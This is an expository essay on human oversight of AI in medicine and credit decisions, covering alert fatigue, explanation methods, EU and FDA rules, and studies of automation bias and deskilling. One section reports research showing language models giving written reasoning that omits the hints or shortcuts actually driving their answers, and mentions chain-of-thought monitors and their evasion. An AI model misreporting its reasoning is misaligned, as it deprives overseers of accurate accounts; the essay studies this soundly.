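Each referral takes attention, and people who receive many pointless ones begin to dismiss them unread. Clinicians call this *alert fatigue*. Hospitals saw it long before current AI, in prescribing software that warns of allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

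A high override rate may reflect wrong alerts rather than carelessness. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) had reviewers judge a sample of overrides. Clinicians had overridden about 77% of allergy alerts, and the reviewers considered 92% of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians had also overridden about 78% of alerts about doses for patients with weak kidneys, but the reviewers considered only 12% of those overrides appropriate. A hospital that switched off its most frequently overridden alerts would have lost useful kidney-dose warnings along with allergy alerts that were mostly unnecessary.

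The same problem arises when users approve a coding agent's actions. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in 2026 that users approve 93% of its permission requests. That figure is as ambiguous as the override rates. If 99% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and a user who approved 93% without reading would still let through nearly every harmful one. Another Anthropic study from 2026, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, found that new users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when needed. This may be a sensible use of attention, but it depends on noticing problems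 in time.

Most remedies are meant to reduce how often people are interrupted. Prescribing software can reserve interruptions for severe risks and show the rest as notes on the screen. It can also take more of the patient's situation into account; Thongprayoon and colleagues blame part of the alert fatigue in kidney care on fixed thresholds that ignore it. Developers can run an AI agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where most actions can do no damage and need no approval. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. A user can also approve a plan once and be asked again only if the agent departs from it, or a second model can screen actions and refer the doubtful ones to a person. The second model needs its own referral threshold, which can be miscalibrated just as the head-scan tool's can.

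Reviewers who receive fewer requests may still not read them. An organisation can test this by adding a few requests that a careful reviewer should refuse, in a setting where approval does no harm, and counting how many are approved. It can also cap the number of referrals each reviewer receives, as Alves and colleagues do in their model. If there are more cases than the caps allow, the organisation has to hire more reviewers, accept more unreviewed errors or give the system less work.

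## Explanation: what the overseer and the affected person are told

A radiologist deciding whether to accept an AI tool's output on a scan has a few minutes at most, and wants to know whether that one output is right. An engineer or auditor has weeks and thousands of outputs, and wants to know what the system relies on in general. A patient or loan applicant may never see the system, and wants to know why a decision went against them and whether they have grounds to contest it.

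The same information can help one of these people and fail another. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied models built to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They mapped the image regions that most influenced each result and showed that the models relied partly on features outside the lungs, such as the letters that mark the left and right sides of the image. The researchers could compare many maps and test their suspicions, but a doctor who saw only one during a shift might well dismiss the highlighted letter as a quirk.

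### Five kinds of information

| Information | Example | What it leaves out | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use and known limits | The manufacturer tested the tool only on adults | Whether this particular output is wrong | Overseer, auditor |
| Calibrated confidence score | 30% of scans with this score show a bleed | Why this scan has that score | Overseer |
| Feature attribution | A coloured patch over one part of the scan | What the tool mistook the patch for, if it is wrong | Engineer, auditor |
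| Similar past cases | Three earlier scans with confirmed diagnoses | Whether the resemblance matters medically | Overseer |
| Counterfactual | A higher income would have led to acceptance | Other changes that would have had the same effect | Affected person |

A radiologist can learn some of a tool's limits from its instructions before she looks at any output. If the manufacturer tested the tool only on adults, for example, she should give its reading of a child's scan little weight. But the instructions can't show her which adult scans the tool has misread. A confidence score helps somewhat, because a flag at 90% deserves more trust than one at 10%, but it doesn't show her where on the scan to look for a mistake.

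A *feature attribution* scores how much each input contributed to an output. For an image, software usually displays these scores as a heat map. A patch of colour shows which region mattered but not how the model classified it, so the patch could look the same for a small bleed as for a harmless calcium deposit. Some heat maps may not reflect the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a model's learned values with random ones, which should have changed the maps completely. With some methods, the maps barely changed.

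Past cases let the radiologist use a skill she already has, comparing one scan with another. But the software selects the cases, and it may rate two scans as similar because they came from the same scanner.

### An attribution and a counterfactual worked through

Suppose a phone company scores people who apply for a contract and accepts anyone with at least 50 points. The formula and figures are invented:

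score = 20 + 10 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 4 × years at current address − 15 × missed payments

An applicant earns €2,000 a month, moved a year ago and has missed one payment. Her score is 20 + 20 + 4 − 15 = 29, so the company refuses her. One way to explain the refusal is to compare her with the average applicant, factor by factor.

| Factor | Applicant | Average applicant | Contribution to the difference |
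|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,000 | €3,000 | −10 |
| Years at address | 1 | 5 | −16 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.4 | −9 |
| Score | 29 | 64 | −35 |

The contributions account for the whole gap of 35 points. Their ranking depends on the comparison, and in this one her short time at her address appears to matter most. The company could instead compare her with its average student applicant, who earns €1,200, has also lived at the same address for one year, has missed 0.2 payments and scores 33. Her income would then contribute +8, her address nothing and her missed payment −12. The formula and the refusal would be the same, but the missed payment would be the only factor counting against her.

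Attribution is harder when factors interact. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value from game theory. It starts from a baseline, switches the factors one at a time to the applicant's values, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order. Suppose the company deducted a further 20 points from anyone who had both moved recently and missed a payment. The method would assign the whole deduction to whichever of the two factors it switched second, so on average each would receive −10 points. The applicant could reasonably conclude that clearing either problem would recover 10 of those points, when it would recover all 20.

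A *counterfactual* describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues for explaining decisions this way, partly because a company can provide a counterfactual without disclosing its model. The applicant, who is 21 points short, would have passed with an income of €4,100 or with six and a quarter years at her address. A clean payment record would have added only 15 points, but would have been enough with an income of €2,600.

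All three statements are true, and the company can choose which to give her. If the company mentions only the income of €4,100, she has no reason to check her payment record. If the missed payment was a clerical error, correcting it would bring her score to 44, and she would then need only €600 more a month instead of €2,100. The attribution lists the missed payment but does not show how far she is from acceptance. Neither explanation shows whether the formula predicts who will pay, or whether time at an address unfairly penalises people who have recently arrived in the country.

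### Whether a language model's stated reasons are its reasons

A language model can write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences, which looks like a better explanation than a heat map. The text is *faithful* if it reflects how the model produced its answer. Researchers test this by changing something that influences the answer and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it.

For one test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Across 13 tasks, biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

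Models trained to reason at length before answering do better, though not reliably. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the models had evidently used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are more than a year old, so the percentages may not hold for their successors.

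The problem is rarer without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both and justified each answer. This kind of rationalisation appeared in 13% of GPT-4o-mini's question pairs but only 0.04% of those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The gap between 0.04% and the 25% has much to do with what each study measured, because contradicting oneself is a different failing from not mentioning a hint, and neither percentage is a general rate of honesty.

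Researchers can directly observe the mismatch between a model's explanation and its computation by looking inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

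Written reasoning is more informative when the model cannot do the task without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model has to put the important steps of a hard task into its text, where a monitor can see them. An auditor therefore has a reason to read the reasoning behind a complicated plan, but less reason to trust a two-line justification for a quick classification. An overseer can still use an unfaithful explanation if it contains something she can check. If a model cites a contract clause, for example, she can read the clause, whatever the model's actual reason for citing it.

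### What the AI Act requires providers to tell overseers

According to the European Commission's summary, Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make the operation of a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to understand its outputs and use them appropriately. Providers must also supply clear instructions. The article does not prescribe any particular technique, such as heat maps or counterfactuals. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links explainability techniques to the parts of Article 13 on explaining outputs, interpreting them and human oversight.

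Article 14(4)(c) requires a provider to supply the system in such a way that the individual overseer can "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. In the European Commission's consolidated text, this duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate". Even with that qualification, the provider must do more than display an explanation on the screen. If radiologists regularly mistook a heat map for an outline of the bleed, the manufacturer would have supplied an interpretation tool without enabling them to interpret the output correctly. Testing with real users would reveal this problem, which a description of the software would not show.

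### The right to contest: *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

People affected by automated decisions already have a right to an explanation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The scope of this right was disputed until February 2025, when the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company objected that the logic was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. The company had told CK little more than that the calculation gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also given her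 information showing that her credit standing was very good, although the operator had turned her down as a poor risk.

CK then had to get that judgment enforced, and the Vienna enforcement court had to decide what the company must disclose to her. An expert advised that the company should disclose her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert said the company should also provide a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

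The Court of Justice held instead that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, and the company could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the system used, because otherwise she cannot effectively exercise her rights to give her point of view and contest the decision.

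For a credit profile, the Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual and has the weakness seen in the phone company's example, because a company can give a true answer that leaves out the factor most worth challenging. The added requirement to identify the data used is therefore important. In CK's case, the company must also explain why its actual profiling produced a different result from the one it had reported to her.

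A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule that withholds such information, as an Austrian provision did. This gives an independent body a chance to check the company's account against its system, though the person may still have no way to do so.

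### Article 86 and decisions that involve a person

The GDPR right, as the Court applied it, concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. CK could rely on it even though the operator, a separate company, had refused the contract. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in an earlier case, SCHUFA, the Court had held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. But if a bank clerk seriously reviews the score along with other evidence, the decision may fall outside this part of the GDPR, and the applicant could lose her explanation because a person was involved.

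Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A job applicant, for example, might learn that a program ranked her 90th out of 100 and that the recruiter read only the first 20 applications.

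According to the European Commission's text, the right under Article 86 extends only to systems in Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Annex III covers credit scoring and recruitment, but a head-scan tool normally comes under Annex I, so its patients would have no right under Article 86 unless the tool also qualified as an emergency triage system, which Annex III includes. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have little practical effect because the GDPR right overshadows it. That seems true of fully automated decisions like CK's. The argument is less persuasive in the recruiter's case, because the recruiter's involvement could put the decision outside the GDPR right.

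### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, explanation can help determine whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding, sets out how the agency interprets them. The agency issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from three weeks earlier.

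Under the fourth criterion, the developer must intend clinicians to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they rely primarily on their own judgement. The FDA recommends giving them:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies
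- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

Most of this information describes the system as a whole. The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic was applied to the particular patient, for instance which of the patient's data match the criteria in a treatment guideline. It also advises developers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the user.

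Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the FDA's fourth criterion even if it explains its advice, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for that advice. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) give the example of software that predicts heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It can satisfy the criterion if it predicts future risk, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Cases between these two are less clear. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, by the law firm Covington (2026), points out that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

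The head-scan tool would remain a device however well it explained its results, because the exemption requires all four criteria and software that analyses medical images fails the first. The fourth criterion is still a useful description of what a radiologist needs from such a tool.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

All these rules assume that a person who understands an output better will judge it better. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) tested this assumption with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some cases they also saw a model's prediction, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians saw heat maps on the chest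 X-rays as well.

Some of the models were deliberately biased. One assigned a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps for such models could highlight parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the diagnosis, which an attentive clinician should have taken as a warning.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
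|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heat maps recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which is compatible with a modest benefit or none. The explanations fairly clearly did not neutralise the bias, because clinicians who saw them still did much worse than they had with no AI. The technique does not seem to have been the problem, since the study used Grad-CAM, which had passed Adebayo's test with randomised models. However, the cases were online vignettes, and clinicians with a real patient might look more carefully or, if they had less time, less carefully.

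Other kinds of explanation have shown a similar pattern. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the important region marked on the image, and others saw example images for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with the marked region and 85.3% with the examples. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Compared with showing examples, marking the region helped physicians accept good advice but did not noticeably help them reject bad advice. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

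Explanations can also make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it is correct. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found this effect in tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so each could correct the other. The explanations produced no better joint results than a simple confidence score. Using a simple model whose workings are visible is no safeguard either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), people estimated flat prices, and those who could see the model's workings were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had overloaded them.

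Studies of language models have found similar effects. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Adding an explanation to the model's answer increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate.

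Some results are more favourable to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like Explainable AI Enhances Melanoma Diagnosis Accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmüller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions. Their accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with software that gave its reasons in terms dermatologists use than with AI that gave no reasons. The studies in Strong and colleagues' review also leaned in favour of explanations. But a gain in average accuracy does not establish that people catch more of the tool's errors. If a tool is right 90% of the time, an explanation that persuades doctors to accept everything the tool reports may raise their average accuracy while removing the only check on the other 10%. The relevant measure for oversight is people's accuracy when the tool is wrong, and the evidence that explanations improve it is weak.

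One reason may be that radiologists treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own, a mistake that Agarwal and colleagues identified. A heat map over a shadow the radiologist had already noticed could strengthen that mistake, because it looks like independent confirmation. Their experiment did not test heat maps, so this is a conjecture.

### Explanations that help people verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision made jointly by a person and a model only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the model's answer is correct. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer. A model can reach a wrong answer by a process that sounds sensible, so an overseer who finds the explanation convincing has learned little about whether the answer is correct.

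An explanation can make an answer easier to check. Finding a way out of a maze may take several minutes, but anyone can follow a marked route and see whether it crosses a wall. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) used mazes in five studies with 731 participants. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation made checking much easier. They made little difference when the task was easy, because people could check the answer just as well without them. The paper treats over-reliance as partly a choice about effort, in which people accept an answer unchecked when checking seems to take more effort than it is worth.

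Kim and colleagues found something comparable outside maze experiments. People relied less on a language model's incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Readers can check an answer against its sources, and a contradiction gives them a reason to check. Explanations that use dermatologists' own criteria may work similarly, because if software reports that a mole has an irregular border, the doctor can look at the border.

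The reply has limits. A bank employee can check the data and reasoning behind a prediction that a borrower will default in two years, but nobody can verify the prediction itself on the day of the application. The argument also does not apply to everyone who needs an explanation. CK needed to know what the company had done with her data, not whether to accept her credit score, so an account of the actual procedure was the right explanation for her. It is also the right one for an auditor who suspects that a model relies on the wrong features.

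The tool's marks help the radiologist identify false alarms more than missed findings. A mark on a flagged scan shows her where to look, and she can often rule out a false alarm by examining that spot. The tool marks nothing on a scan it has not flagged, so she has to read the whole scan to verify that it is clear.

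## Competency: whether the overseer can judge the output

A radiologist who checks that an unflagged scan is really clear has to read it as if the tool did not exist. Whether she can do so depends on her competency, which has four parts:

- knowledge of the subject, such as how to tell a small bleed from a harmless calcium deposit
- knowledge of this system's limits, such as the fact that the manufacturer tested it only on adults
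- awareness of her own tendency to defer to it
- recent practice at the task without its help

An overseer can have some of these competencies and lack others. A radiologist who trained alongside the tool may know its common mistakes but have read few scans without it. A senior neuroradiologist may read scans expertly but not know that an update changed the tool's cut-off.

### Which overseers need which skills

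Gaube and colleagues' three groups of overseers need these skills in different forms.

| | Real-time: radiologist | Systemic: clinical safety officer | Compliance: compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Can read the scan alone | Knows which errors harm patients, and enough statistics to measure them | Knows the law, and enough medicine to recognise an incident |
| Knowledge of the system's limits | Knows which patients and scanners cause trouble | Knows error rates by version and patient group | Knows the use for which the provider designed it |
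| Awareness of deference | To a single output | To a dashboard or the vendor's figures | To a completed form |
| Practice without help | Reads scans with the tool off | Recalculates figures from the original cases | Follows a case through the original records |

Practising without AI matters most for the radiologist, because she may be the last person to look at the scan before it affects the patient. But excellent radiologists can't make up for a safety officer who doesn't understand error rates. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns that a patient may have sepsis, before anyone had independently evaluated it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that an outside check of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Doctors who saw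 one alert at a time could not have worked out these rates, however good they were at recognising sepsis.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers and staff

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article lists competence and training separately, so a hospital cannot comply just by sending everyone on a course. Support presumably includes enough time to read a scan and a colleague to ask. The article sets no minimum hours, exam or qualification, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The hospital therefore decides first what is necessary, and an authority might not review that decision until something has gone wrong.

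Article 14(4) gives the provider a related duty to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its capacities and limits, under point (a), and to remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, under point (b). A manufacturer might do this with training material, or with a screen that asks for the radiologist's own reading before showing the tool's. But a radiologist who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong reading. Neither article mentions recent practice without AI, though a regulator could reasonably treat it as part of the "necessary competence".

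Article 4, on AI literacy, is broader and weaker. It covers AI systems at every risk level and anyone who operates or uses them on an organisation's behalf. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. A receptionist who knows that a chatbot can invent an appointment has some AI literacy, but this is separate from expertise such as the ability to read a head scan.

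Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows how legislators changed the article in July 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, and those measures must now be "to support the development of AI literacy". The Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, has to adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

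There is a good case for the change. The Act never defined a sufficient level of AI literacy, and an employer can't make anyone learn from a course it pays for. Small firms with no legal department had the most trouble guessing what an inspector would accept. High-risk systems also have their own, stricter rule in Article 26(2), so a general article can reasonably demand less. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed the new wording as pragmatic and also welcomed legislators' decision to keep the article. AI Campus, a German provider of free AI courses, offers some of them as help with Article 4, so it has an interest in keeping the duty.

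The argument against the new text is that it requires effort instead of results. An authority could previously ask whether staff knew enough, but a company could now point to a course that half its staff failed and argue that it had supported their development. The timing makes this worse, because the weakened Article 4 is currently the only one of these duties in force.

Losing the word "sufficient" probably makes little practical difference. The words "to their best extent" already qualified the old duty, and an authority would have struggled to enforce an undefined level against an employer who had made some effort. But "sufficient" was the only word from which authorities and courts could have developed a standard over time. The Board's recommendations might serve as a substitute, but they will not be binding.

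### Training for health workers in Europe

In July 2026 Hans Kluge, the World Health Organization's regional director for Europe, told a press conference in Lisbon that only one in five countries in the region provides AI education for health-care students. One in four offers AI training to health workers, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). Nearly two-thirds of countries already use AI in diagnostics, according to *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible* (Kluge, 2026).

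The figures are probably older than the speech. They seem to come from a 2024 and 2025 WHO/Europe survey, which 50 of the region's 53 member states answered, according to WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor’s AI safe?* (2025). Some countries may have started courses since. The figures also count countries, not hospitals or people. A hospital in a country with no national programme may train every radiologist on the tool it uses, and a national course may explain neural networks without covering the software students will use.

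### Wrong suggestions and the experience of the reader

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects people against a faulty tool. In the study, 27 radiologists at three levels of experience each read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. They also saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI system but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

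| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that checked only those cases would have seen no reason to prefer the more experienced radiologists. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still misread over half of those mammograms. The least experienced were also the most likely to be misled by suggestions that overstated how suspicious the image was.

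The effect may not be the same size in a clinic. As Sánchez points out, 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and the readings had no consequences for patients. It is unclear which way the error rate distorts the result. Frequent mistakes give readers more chances to become suspicious, so rarer ones might be even harder to catch. The percentages also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how often the same radiologists would have erred without any suggestion.

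Experience protected readers better in a smaller study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 cases with and without AI. In some cases, the software marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only seven with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers, this could be luck, but experts may also find a false alarm easier to dismiss than a wrong rating on a scale, because the software marks the spot to check.

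Findings that the AI misses are harder to catch, even for skilled people. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI, so the problem was not a lack of medical knowledge. The study was small, and its test set contained unusually many AI errors. But if the effect is real, a hospital can't establish that someone is a competent overseer by testing how well she reads scans without the tool.

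People show the same tendency with advice from humans. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their diagnoses suffered about equally. A course that covers only how AI fails may therefore address just part of the broader problem of how people weigh any confident advice when they are unsure.

### Faulty advice after 20 hours of AI training

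*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

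Physicians given unaltered model recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This gap is an average over all six cases, so if the whole loss fell on the three with errors, it averaged about 28 points in those cases. Participants didn't have to consult the model, but about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

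The trial shows that a fairly long course does not make physicians immune. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 30.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a related trial, which 58 physicians in Pakistan completed. Both groups had taken the training, so the trial measured the benefit of access to a language model, not of the course. Physicians with access scored 71.4%, which was 11.5 points below the model working alone, and those without it scored 42.6%. An earlier trial with 50 physicians, also described by Sánchez, had found almost no benefit from access to GPT-4, with scores of 76% with the model and 74% without. The larger benefit in the later trial can't simply be attributed to training, because the physicians without a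 model also scored far lower than those in the earlier trial, so the cases, the marking or the participants must have differed greatly too.

A reminder at the moment of decision may do more than a course some weeks earlier. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians saw six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without the cues (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial may overstate the benefit, since other models can probably detect an error planted by a researcher more easily than one they would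 have made themselves, and the light would be green for an error that all the models share.

All these experiments used written cases or test images. There is less evidence from ordinary clinics, but it is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether the chatbot had assisted the consultation. They did little better than chance, which suggests that physicians were not simply adopting its assessments. However, notes that look alike on average could still contain an occasional copied error, and the comparison was not designed to find such errors.

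### Unaided skill after AI arrives: the colonoscopy studies

Skill can also fade. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

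Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the cause was a loss of skill, about six in every hundred patients left with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier.

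Sánchez explains why the fall may not mean that AI eroded the doctors' ability. The study was observational and had no comparison group that never received AI, so a seasonal pattern or another change at the centres could have caused the fall. The patients may also have differed between the two periods. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but they could not adjust for unmeasured ones. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their ability but searched less carefully when the software was off, which a manager could address more easily than a loss of ability.

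In a later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors in Norway, first without AI, then with it, and then after its removal. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
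|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped only the inexperienced doctors, and only while it was on, although Pedersen and colleagues had expected it to help both groups and the benefit to last. The apparent gain that remained after its removal almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination, because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few examinations in the last phase. The researchers found no significant loss of skill in either group.

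This contradicts the Polish result less directly than it seems to, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI. The Polish situation is more relevant to oversight, because a hospital that buys a tool normally keeps using it, and its staff work unaided only when the tool fails or does not cover a patient.

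The Norwegian study could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The study did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would not have detected a decline limited to those. Three of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations each in the last phase. The inexperienced group's examinations in that phase took place an average of 17 months after those in the first, so extra experience could have hidden a decline.

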